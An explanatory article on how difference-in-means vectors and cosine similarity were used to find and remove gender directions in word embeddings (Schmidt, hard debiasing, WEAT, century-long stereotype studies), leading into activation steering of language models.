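# Difference in means and cosine similarity, from word-embedding debiasing to steering language models

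## What are word vectors, cosine similarity and concept directions?

Programs that process language usually represent a word or passage as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. To take a difference in means, researchers average the vectors in each of two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other, which gives an arrow from one group towards the other. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. An arrow that researchers take to represent a concept, such as gender or truth, is called a concept direction. In the mid-2010s, researchers looked for gender directions in word vectors to weaken the stereotypes there. In the 2020s, others applied the same arithmetic to the internal states of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to change what the models write.

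### Vectors from neighbouring words

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the company the word keeps in text. It rests on an idea that linguists put forward in the 1950s under the name of the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who has never met the word, but finds it sautéed with garlic and served over rice, where spinach and chard also turn up, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is, more or less: another name for it is water spinach.)

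The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words occur near certain others, among them these:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector with three entries. To compare two rows one needs the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the length of a vector, which is the square root of its dot product with itself:

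u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

‖u‖ = √(u · u)

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine equals 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for two at a right angle and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. On the counts above, *digital* and *information* have a cosine of about 0.996, and *cherry* and *information* have one of about 0.018. The *information* row is more than twice as long as the *digital* row because its counts are larger, but dividing by the lengths keeps this difference from affecting the cosine. Many researchers rescale every vector to length 1 beforehand, as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues did in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). The cosine of two such vectors equals their dot product.

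Count vectors are unwieldy because they have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the entries are zero. Word2vec, a family of algorithms that Google researchers published in 2013, instead learns short vectors without zeros. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors for three million words and phrases, learned from Google News articles.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other, skip-gram, goes the opposite way and predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram gives every word w two vectors, an input vector v(w) for when it is the word in the middle and an output vector v′(w) for when it is a neighbour. The probability that a word c turns up near w is then

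p(c | w) = exp(v′(c) · v(w)) / Σₓ exp(v′(x) · v(w))

where the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. A large dot product means a likely neighbour. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 (the name for this formula is softmax). Training consists of going through the text and adjusting all the vectors, a little at a time, so that the neighbours which do occur become more probable.

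The sum is expensive, since a vocabulary may hold anything from a hundred thousand to ten million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore replaced it with negative sampling. For each true neighbour c the algorithm draws k words x₁, …, xₖ at random and maximises

log σ(v′(c) · v(w)) + log σ(−v′(x₁) · v(w)) + … + log σ(−v′(xₖ) · v(w))

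where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They found 5 to 20 random words useful for small corpora, and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. Each step moves the vector of w towards the output vector of its true neighbour and away from those of the random words. *Spinach* and *ongchoi* have many neighbours in common, so training pulls both towards the same output vectors, and they end up close together. At no point does anyone supply a definition or a label. Once training is over, users normally keep the input vectors and throw the output vectors away.

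### Why a difference can carry a relation

Nothing in this procedure asks for relations between words to come out as arrows, and yet to a fair degree they do. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector: *apple* minus *apples* is close to *car* minus *cars*. (Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an older design than word2vec.) This gives a way to solve analogies. For "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes

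y = b − a + c

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with y. With *man*, *king* and *woman* in the three places, y is king − man + woman, and the nearest word is *queen*. The search, as Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues ran it, leaves out the three words of the question. If all vectors have length 1, the winner is the word x with the largest value of cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c), that is, a word similar to *king* and to *woman* and unlike *man*.

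Why should this work? *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) sets out a statistical reason, due to Levy and Goldberg and to Pennington and colleagues. For most context words c,

p(c | man) / p(c | woman) ≈ p(c | king) / p(c | queen)

Both ratios are about 1 for context words like *sleep* or *food*. For gendered context words such as *he*, *she* or *dress*, the ratios are either both above 1 or both below it.

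The skip-gram formula turns these ratios into differences. Its logarithm, log p(c | w), is v′(c) · v(w) minus a term that depends on w alone. So the logarithm of the left-hand ratio is v′(c) · (man − woman) plus a constant, and that of the right-hand ratio is v′(c) · (king − queen) plus another constant. If the two ratios agree for every c, then the leftover vector

r = (man − woman) − (king − queen)

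has the same dot product with every output vector in the vocabulary. Output vectors point in a great many directions, and only a vector near zero can have the same dot product with all of them. Hence man − woman ≈ king − queen, which is the analogy rearranged.

The argument is approximate, because the ratios agree only roughly and negative sampling does not fit the softmax probabilities exactly. *Analogies Explained* (2019) breaks the remaining gap between king − man + woman and *queen* into error terms. These depend on how well the pair *man, queen* could replace the pair *king, woman* in text, and on how statistically dependent the words within each pair are. In its example, the sum of the errors is smaller for *queen* than for other words, but not zero.

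Whether an analogy works also depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a miniature language in which every word has two yes-or-no attributes, so that *man* is (−1, −1), *woman* (−1, 1), *king* (1, −1) and *queen* (1, 1). A three-dimensional embedding solves the analogy "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*" exactly. A two-dimensional embedding loses the gender coordinate, so *king* and *queen* get the same vector.

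### Projection, removal and difference in means

Suppose, then, that a vector g of length 1 represents gender, and that it points from male towards female. The projection of a word vector u on g is the part of u that lies along g:

proj(u) = (u · g) g

(If g has some other length, one divides by ‖g‖² as well.) Direction removal subtracts that part:

u′ = u − (u · g) g

The vector u′ has no component along g, because u′ · g = u · g − (u · g)(g · g), which is 0 since g · g = 1.

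For example, in two dimensions, let *nurse* be (0.6, 0.8) and let g be (1, 0). The vector for *nurse* has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and g also has length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, 0.6. The projection of *nurse* onto g is (0.6, 0). Subtracting this projection leaves (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8, and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). This subtraction is the core step of hard debiasing, the 2016 algorithm that removes a gender direction from neutral words and makes gendered pairs symmetric about it.

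Removal also changes the cosine similarity between words. If a second example word, *surgeon*, is at (−0.6, 0.8), its cosine with *nurse* is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. After removal and rescaling, both words are at (0, 1), so their cosine is 1. It rises this much only because the example has just one other dimension. In a table with 300 dimensions, 299 remain after the removal, and two words can still differ in any of them.

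One can also remove only part of the component along g. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, write the general operation as u + λ proj(u). Setting λ = −1 gives the full removal above, λ = −0.5 halves the component, and a positive λ enlarges it.

All this takes g as given. The simplest way to get one is from a single pair of words, *woman* minus *man*, but each word of a pair brings along a good deal that has nothing to do with gender. Averaging over more examples should dilute the rest. If A is a set of examples with the concept and B a set without it, the difference in means is

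d = (1/|A|) Σₐ a − (1/|B|) Σᵦ b

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of examples, the first sum adds up the vectors a in A, and the second those b in B. Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1. With one example on each side, the formula reduces to the plain offset of the analogies.

As an example of this dilution, suppose two female words have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and two male words have (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The averages are (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), and their difference is (1.4, 0). The second coordinate cancels, and rescaling the difference to length 1 gives back g = (1, 0).

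The second coordinate cancelled because its average was the same in both groups. If the male words were (−0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0) instead, the difference would be (1.6, 0.4), which tilts towards whatever the second coordinate represents. The difference in means includes every feature on which the two groups differ on average. This is why researchers use contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept of interest. When A contains one input from each pair and B contains the other, d is also the average of the differences within the pairs.

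For any vector u, the dot product of u with the difference in means d is u's average dot product with the members of A minus its average dot product with the members of B. If all the word vectors, including u, have length 1, the dot products with the members of A and B are cosine similarities, so u · d measures how much more similar the word is, on average, to group A than to group B.

### From fixed vectors to activations

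A word embedding has one vector for *mouse*, whether the text is about a rodent or a computer device, while in a language model the word's vector changes with the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin note that the standard architecture for language models is the transformer, which usually processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a learned table, as in a word embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at *mouse* can include information from *clicked* earlier in the sentence. The other part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector that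 the model computes at a given layer and token position for a given input.

What makes the arithmetic of word vectors look applicable here is how the layers combine their results. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running sum, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. If e is the token's vector from the table, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer k add at that position, then the residual stream after layer l is

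hₗ = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₗ + mₗ

This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation, used 512. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at a position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

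That last step is the skip-gram formula again, with h in place of v(w). Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It has only the two tables, so it can at best learn how often one token follows another (*Obama* after *Barack*, say). Such a model closely resembles word2vec. A real language model differs from the zero-layer one only through the terms its layers add, which depend on the rest of the text.

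Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect gender, or any other concept, to have its own coordinate, as it did in the two-dimensional example. It makes more sense to look for a direction, which may involve all the coordinates.

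The difference in means carries over with hardly a change. In place of two lists of words there are two sets of prompts, A and B, and in place of word vectors there are activations at one layer l and one token position:

dₗ = (1/|A|) Σₐ hₗ(a) − (1/|B|) Σᵦ hₗ(b)

where a and b now run over the prompts in each set. Most studies, according to Cyberey and colleagues, take the activation at the last token. In a model that works from left to right, that is the only position where the vector can depend on the whole prompt. The formula gives a separate candidate direction for every layer, whereas a word embedding gives only one. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + c·d for some chosen number c, in order to change the model's output.

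## Who first removed a gender direction from word vectors, and how?

Direction removal is older than word2vec, and one of its early uses was in search. Suppose someone interested in spiders searches for "web NOT internet". Most search systems would fetch the documents that match *web* and then discard those that contain the string *internet*, so they would keep a page about browsers and modems that never uses that word. In *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, Widdows (2003) instead changed the query by removing the part of the vector for *web* that lay along the vector for *internet*.

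Widdows also added the operation to Infomap, a program from Stanford University. Infomap makes word vectors by counting how often each word occurs near a set of common content words, then compressing the counts to a hundred or so dimensions. The operation appears in its documentation as "a NOT b", and the formula is the one for direction removal in the previous section, with b in place of g. The new query therefore has a cosine of zero with *internet*. A document's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, so a page full of *browser* and *modem* lies close to *internet* and scores low against the new query, even if the word *internet* never occurs on the page. If a query has two unwanted words, the operation removes the whole plane that contains both of their vectors. According to the documentation, the operation has "interesting strengths (and interesting weaknesses)" compared with an ordinary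 NOT.

Lewis (2020) found this kind of negation somewhat unsatisfactory, because a word and its negation become different kinds of thing. *Internet* is one vector, while "NOT internet" is the whole space at right angles to it, which has only one dimension fewer than the full space. This matters little for search, where there is always a word like *web* to start from. When the direction is gender, removing it from a word leaves the word with no component along the female–male axis, rather than turning it into its opposite.

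### Schmidt's two gender vectors

Ben Schmidt, who worked in the digital humanities (roughly, the study of literature and history with computers), applied the operation to gender in two blog posts in October 2015. *Bookworm on vector space models* (2015), a notice on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists them under 25 and 30 October. According to *Word Vectors in the Eighteenth Century*, a conference abstract from the same field, most digital humanities work on word vectors had circulated on blogs rather than in journals or proceedings.

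Schmidt (2015), in *Word Embeddings for the Digital Humanities*, introduced the operation under its textbook name, vector rejection. His example was the word *bank* in an embedding of American newspapers from about 1860 to 1922, where *bank* had a cosine of 0.66 with *cashier* and 0.275 with *river*. He removed the directions of *cashier*, *depositors* and *check* from *bank*, one after the other. *River* then became the nearest word other than *bank*, though its cosine had risen only to 0.298. Schmidt pointed out that the method works mainly by removing the other meaning.

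For the second post, *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) trained a 500-dimensional skip-gram embedding on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors. He subtracted the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* and looked for the words with the highest and lowest cosine similarities to the result. Besides pronouns, he found *jerk* at the male end and *ditzy*, *flighty* and *goddess* at the female end.

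Later in the same post he built a second gender vector from lists of words. The female list was *woman, she, her, hers, ms, herself*, and the male list was *man, he, his, him, mr, himself, herself*. This vector is exactly a difference in means, because his R package, wordVectors, returns the mean of the vectors when given several words. Schmidt had already described such a list as an average in the first post.

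The second *herself* looks like a slip, but it is nearly harmless. The word has weight 1/6 from the female list and −1/7 from the male list, so it almost cancels out, with a net weight of 1/42. The vector also gets a little shorter, but length doesn't affect cosine similarity.

Schmidt used this difference in means only to score words. When he came to remove gender, he went back to single pairs:

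1. remove *he* − *she* from every vector in the embedding;
2. remove *man* − *woman* from every vector that results.

He wanted to see how words would relate in meaning without the patterns that map onto gender. In the original embedding, the nearest neighbours of *she* included *her*, *lady*, *bubbly* and *ditzy*. After he removed the gender direction, *he* came first and *his* third, *guy* moved from 1,826th to about sixth, and *professor* replaced *teacher*. The closest word to *bossy* had been *pushy*, and now *arrogant* and *cocky* were fairly close too.

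Schmidt then searched for pairs of a male-leaning and a female-leaning word that were each other's closest match after he removed the gender direction. He found 377 pairs. Many were predictable, such as *uncle* and *aunt*, but others were *genius* and *goddess*, *surgeon* and *nurse*, and *philosophy* and *sociology*. He was mostly exploring how students write about their teachers, though near the end he mentions a tool for detecting bias among other things one might build.

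The wordVectors package can also stretch an embedding along a direction instead of flattening it. An example in its documentation multiplies the gender component by four and names the result "more_sexist". (In the notation of the previous section, this is u + λ proj(u) with λ = 3.)

### What two removals in a row leave behind

Schmidt's two-step removal has a flaw that is easy to miss. Let g₁ be the direction of the first pair and g₂ that of the second, both with length 1, and let c be their cosine. The first step turns a word vector u into a vector u₁ with no component along g₁. The second step subtracts (u₁ · g₂) g₂. If g₂ is not at a right angle to g₁, this subtraction changes the component along g₁ as well, and since that component was zero, it no longer is:

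u₂ · g₁ = −c (u₁ · g₂)

In the earlier example, *nurse* is at (0.6, 0.8) and g₁ = (1, 0) points towards female. If g₂ is (0.8, 0.6), then c = 0.8. The first step gives (0, 0.8). The dot product of this with g₂ is 0.48, so the second step subtracts (0.384, 0.288) and leaves (−0.384, 0.512). Along g₁, *nurse* has moved from 0.6 on the female side to 0.384 on the male side.

After the first step, *he* and *she* are the same vector, because they differed only along g₁, and they stay identical from then on. This is why *he* is the nearest neighbour of *she*. But *man* and *woman* do not merge, and with c = 0.8 the distance between them is still 48% of what it was originally.

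Removing both directions completely means removing the plane that contains them, as in the search query with two unwanted words. To do this, one first removes g₁, then takes the part of g₂ at a right angle to g₁, rescales it to length 1, and removes that too. How much of the two directions remained in Schmidt's embedding depends on the cosine between his two pairs. The remainder probably makes little difference when browsing lists of neighbours, but the embedding was not strictly genderless even when measured by his own two pairs.

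### Ten pairs and one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe Schmidt's posts as independent of their own work, and his approach as similar but simpler. Schmidt removed gender from every word's vector, while they wanted to remove it from words like *nurse* and *programmer* but keep it in words like *queen* and *mother*, which are gendered by definition.

They first checked that gender in their Google News embedding was related to stereotypes. They cut the vocabulary to 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, and projected the occupations among them onto *she* − *he*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the male end. The positions had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of the same occupations, and 0.81 with the positions in a second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm,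 GloVe.

They used ten pairs of words because a single pair captures more than gender (*man* can also mean humanity, or be a verb, as in "man the station"). To test each pair, they asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition or by stereotype, and kept the 50 male and 50 female words suggested most often for each kind. They then classified each word by which member of the pair it was closer to, such as *she* or *he*. The percentages show the share of words classified correctly.

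| Pair | By definition | By stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she – he | 92% | 89% |
| her – his | 84% | 87% |
| woman – man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary – John | 75% | 87% |
| herself – himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter – son | 93% | 91% |
| mother – father | 91% | 85% |
| gal – guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl – boy | 90% | 86% |
| female – male | 84% | 75% |

The gender direction of 2016 was a first principal component, which is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. It was not the average of the ten differences, though it is easy to remember the paper that way.

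Bolukbasi and colleagues centre each pair on its own midpoint. If dᵢ is the difference between the two words of pair i, the words then sit at +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. The first principal component of all these points is the vector g of length 1 that makes

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (dₙ · g)²

as large as possible. The mean of the differences, rescaled to length 1, is the vector that makes the same sum without the squares as large as possible.

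The squares have consequences. Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their mean is (1.5, 0.5), which points 18.4 degrees above the horizontal axis. The principal component points at 13.3 degrees, because squaring gives the longer difference more weight. If one rescales both differences to length 1 first, the two methods agree on 22.5 degrees. (The paper does this rescaling for a chart of how much variance each component explains, but not in the algorithm as written.)

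To see when the methods part company, call the mean difference m. Then

average of (dᵢ · g)² = (m · g)² + variance of the dᵢ · g

The difference in means depends only on the first term on the right, while the principal component is also pulled toward directions along which the pairs disagree. The two methods give the same line if all the differences are parallel, or if their variation along m is uncorrelated with their variation perpendicular to m and the disagreement is not too large. But for the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the principal component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the mean and is the direction along which the pairs disagree.

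Mistakes also affect the methods differently. If someone enters the second pair of the first example the wrong way round, as (−1, −1), the squares do not change, so the principal component stays the same, but the mean changes to (0.5, −0.5). However, a principal component has no built-in sign, so a person has to check which end is female.

Centring each pair on its own midpoint is essential here. Standard software for principal components first subtracts the overall mean. Given the differences (2, 0) and (1, 1), it would leave (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), removing the part that the pairs have in common, which is the gender direction.

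For the ten real pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component explained most of the variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors would. The differences within the pairs therefore point mostly the same way, and I expect their mean to lie close to the principal component. The choice between these two estimators starts to matter when the examples are noisier than *she* and *he*.

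Averaging entered this literature soon afterwards, when Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, took the mean of the differences between the vectors of paired male and female words. Their method, GN-GloVe, trains a new embedding with the GloVe algorithm rather than repairing a finished one, and is designed to confine gender to a reserved part of each vector. In the rest of each vector, an added penalty discourages neutral words from having a component along the mean difference, which the training procedure repeatedly re-estimates.

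### Neutralize, Equalize and Soften

With g in hand, hard debiasing has two steps. Neutralize is direction removal followed by rescaling to length 1, for every word on a list of neutral words. (The published version also allows for several gender directions at right angles to each other, in which case one removes them all.)

Neutralize alone does not make *babysit* equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*, because those two words also differ in ways that g does not capture. For example, if g is (1, 0), *babysit* is (0.6, 0.8), *grandmother* is (0.8, 0.6) and *grandfather* is (0, 1), then *babysit* starts with a cosine of 0.96 with *grandmother* and 0.8 with *grandfather*. Neutralize moves *babysit* to (0, 1), which changes the cosines to 0.6 and 1, so *babysit* is now closer to *grandfather* and the gap has grown from 0.16 to 0.4.

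Equalize deals with this by rebuilding the pair. Write μ for the average of the two words and ν for what is left of μ after one removes its component along g. Each word e of the pair then becomes

e → ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

with a plus for the word that was further along g and a minus for the other. In the example, μ is (0.4, 0.8) and ν is (0, 0.8), so *grandmother* moves to (0.6, 0.8) and *grandfather* to (−0.6, 0.8). Both now have a cosine of 0.8 with *babysit*. The same holds for every neutral word and every equalized pair: the neutral word has no component along g, and the two words of the pair differ in nothing else.

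Subtracting the average matters because *male* and *female* both lay on the female side of g in this embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason. If they had only stretched each word's own gender component, the two words would have ended up at the same point.

Equalize also destroys distinctions that someone may want to keep. One can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it, and a language program should know that. For such cases they offered a gentler alternative, Soften, which looks for one linear transformation T of the whole embedding that minimises

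‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W holds all the word vectors as columns, N the neutral ones, and B the gender direction. The first term adds up the squared changes in the dot products between words, so it grows as the embedding gets distorted. The second adds up the squared dot products of the neutral words with the gender direction after the transformation. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and they used 0.2. A very large λ pushes the neutral words' gender component towards zero, as Neutralize does.

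### Which words lose their gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide separately which words should be neutral, because the geometry doesn't determine this. They found it easier to list the gender-specific words and treat the rest as neutral. To make the list, they searched dictionary definitions for words like *female*, *man* and *sister*, then checked the results by hand, treating a word as neutral when in doubt. For example, the definition of *vest* mentions men, but people of any gender wear vests, so *vest* counts as neutral.

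They ended up with 218 gender-specific words. Some are clearly gendered (*he*, *queen*, *waitress*) and some are debatable, such as *feminism*, *beard*, *diva* and *barbershop*. They treated the other 26,159 words in the reduced vocabulary as neutral by default. They acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

The full embedding has three million entries, too many to label this way, so they trained a linear classifier on the 218 words and used it to label the rest. This brought the gender-specific list to 6,449 words. The classifier's accuracy on words left out of training was about 95% with the two classes weighted equally, but its F-score, which balances missed words against false alarms, was only 0.63. Gender-specific words are so rare that even a small error rate among the neutral ones produces many false alarms, and each false alarm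 is a word that keeps a stereotype the algorithm was supposed to remove.

### What the 2016 tests found

The main test generated analogies by searching for pairs of words x and y whose difference points the same way as *she* − *he*. Each pair's score was cos(*she* − *he*, x − y), or zero if the words were more than a distance of 1 apart, since words with nothing in common make poor analogies. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. Before debiasing, the pairs they marked as stereotypes included *sewing* and *carpentry*, and *nurse* and *surgeon*.

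A majority of the workers saw a stereotype in 29 pairs (19%) before hard debiasing and in 9 (6%) after it. (The text of the paper counts five workers out of ten as a majority, but the ratings in its appendix give 29 and 9 only with a threshold of six. A threshold of five gives 38 and 13, which is about as steep a drop.) The number of pairs that the workers found appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*, stayed similar. The original embedding completed the analogy "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" with *nurse*, and the debiased one completed it with *physician*. Soften removed less of the bias.

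I think this result is weaker evidence than it looks. After hard debiasing, *she* − *he* lies entirely along g, and neutral words have no component along g. The difference between two neutral words is therefore at a right angle to *she* − *he*, and the pair scores zero. *Nurse* and *surgeon* cannot come up again, whatever else the embedding still encodes about either word. Only pairs with at least one gender-specific word remain eligible, and each of the nine surviving stereotypes, such as *hostess* and *bartender* or *maid* and *housekeeper*, contains a word from the list of 218. The test confirms that the algorithm did what its formulas require, but it provides little evidence about associations that never depended on g.

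The evidence that debiasing did no damage is more independent. It comes from three standard benchmarks. Two of them, RG and WS, measure whether words that people consider related have similar vectors, and the third tests ordinary analogies.

| Embedding | RG | WS | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

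On the full three million entries, hard debiasing moved RG from 76.1 to 76.5 and WS from 70.0 to 69.7, and left the analogy score at 71.2. Such small changes are not very surprising, because the method removes only one of 300 dimensions from most words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that the similarities between neutral words might also be biased. They projected the occupations onto *softball* − *football* and found *receptionist* and *waitress* near the *softball* end, presumably because all three words lean female. To estimate how much of a similarity came from gender, they removed g from both words, rescaled them, and measured what fraction of the similarity disappeared. It was 67% for *receptionist* and *softball*, and about zero for *pitcher* and *softball*. After hard debiasing, *infielder* and *major leaguer* joined *pitcher* at the *softball* end, though *bookkeeper* was still fourth.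 The researchers called this a promising qualitative improvement but said they had no ground truth to measure it against. Later researchers found ways to measure the bias between neutral words, and found that much of it had survived debiasing.

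## How was bias measured with cosines?

The analogy test of 2016 needed ten crowd workers for every pair of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a score, DirectBias, that anyone can compute from the vectors alone. It takes a list N of words that ought to be neutral and averages how closely they line up with the gender direction g:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, a word counts as 1 if it has any gender component, which might suit college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to the size of its cosine with g. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the score with c = 1 was 0.08, and the researchers concluded that many occupation words have a substantial component along g.

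The DirectBias score is hard to judge without a baseline. In 300 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the occupations line up with gender a little less than twice as closely as random vectors would. Because the score uses absolute values, it also doesn't show which gender a word leans toward, so reversing the leanings of *nurse* and *surgeon* would not change it.

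### The Word Embedding Association Test

A measure that keeps the sign came from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), psychologists time people as they pair concepts, and people respond faster when the two concepts seem similar to them. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) replaced reaction time with cosine similarity to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

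The test needs four lists of words. Two contain targets, X and Y, for example eight male and eight female first names. The other two contain attributes, A and B, for example career words (*executive*, *salary*, *office*) and family words (*home*, *parents*, *wedding*). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A name with a positive score is closer to the career words, and one with a negative score is closer to the family words. The effect size compares the two lists of targets:

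effect size = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. One pools the targets, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and counts the share of splits with a larger gap than the real one. That share is the p-value. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 splits. (The paper's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets.)

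Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from published psychological studies. They used whole baskets of words because most words have several meanings, which makes a comparison of two single words noisy. Their main embedding was a GloVe table trained on 840 billion words of web text, and they repeated everything on the Google News word2vec table. These are five of their ten tests, with the effect sizes from the original human studies alongside:

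| Targets | Attributes | GloVe | word2vec | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| male / female names | career / family | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| math / arts | male / female terms | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 | 1.42 |

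In GloVe, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for flowers and insects and about 10⁻³ for careers and families. All ten tests were significant in GloVe, and nine were significant in word2vec. The exception was the test of young and old names, which has few target words, and these are fairly rare in the Google News text.

The IAT and WEAT columns are not on the same scale, because the IAT figure depends on how much people vary and the WEAT figure depends on how much words vary. Caliskan and colleagues therefore warn against reading the third row as evidence that the embedding is more than twice as biased as people are.

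### The test as a difference in means

WEAT looks unlike anything in the debiasing algorithm, but it is the same arithmetic. As noted earlier, when all vectors have length 1, a word's dot product with a difference in means is its average cosine with one list minus its average cosine with the other, and that is the score s. With ŵ, â and b̂ for the vectors w, a and b divided by their lengths,

s(w, A, B) = ŵ · d, where d = (1/|A|) Σₐ â − (1/|B|) Σᵦ b̂

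In the two-dimensional example from the first section, d was (1.4, 0) and *nurse* was (0.6, 0.8), so the score of *nurse* is 0.84. Averaging the cosines gives the same score, because the average is 0.98 with the female words and 0.14 with the male words.

The two lists of targets work the same way. The top of the effect-size fraction is

(average of x̂ over X − average of ŷ over Y) · d

so WEAT takes two differences in means, one from the targets and one from the attributes, and asks whether they point the same way. (Later work on language models compares steering vectors by cosine in a similar spirit.) It makes no difference to this dot product which pair of lists one calls the targets, though it does to the standard deviation underneath.

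DirectBias is closely related to s. Since s = ‖d‖ cos(w, d), replacing the principal component g with d makes DirectBias (with c = 1) equal to the average absolute value of s, divided by ‖d‖. Removing d from a word vector makes its score exactly zero, whatever else the vector contains. A WEAT score of zero after debiasing with the same words is therefore no more informative than the disappearance of the analogies in 2016.

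### Following stereotypes through a century

A bias score is more convincing if it agrees with data from outside the embedding. Caliskan and colleagues checked for such agreement using a variant of s that divides by the spread of the word's cosines with the attribute words. Across 50 occupations, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women.

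Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison over time. They used nine embeddings, each trained on American books and other texts from one decade between 1910 and 1990. For each group of people, they averaged the vectors of words that represent it, such as *she* and *female* for women, or twenty typical last names for an ethnic group. They measured how much closer an occupation or adjective was to one group's average than to another's.

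They used ordinary distance for this, not cosine, but it hardly matters. For a word m of length 1 and group averages v₁ and v₂,

‖m − v₁‖² − ‖m − v₂‖² = 2 m · (v₂ − v₁) + ‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖²

The first term on the right is twice the dot product with a difference in means, and the rest is the same for every word. Garg and colleagues' measure leaves out the squares, which changes the scale a little from word to word. They found that it correlated above 0.95 with the cosine version in most cases.

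In the Google News embedding, the measure accounted for about half the variance in women's share of occupations in 2015 (r² = 0.499, a correlation of about 0.7). The fit was weaker in the older embeddings, with an r² as low as 0.123 in one decade. But the relationship was similar from decade to decade, which a comparison over time requires. On average, the embeddings associated occupations more with men than with women throughout the period, but this bias shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered those occupations.

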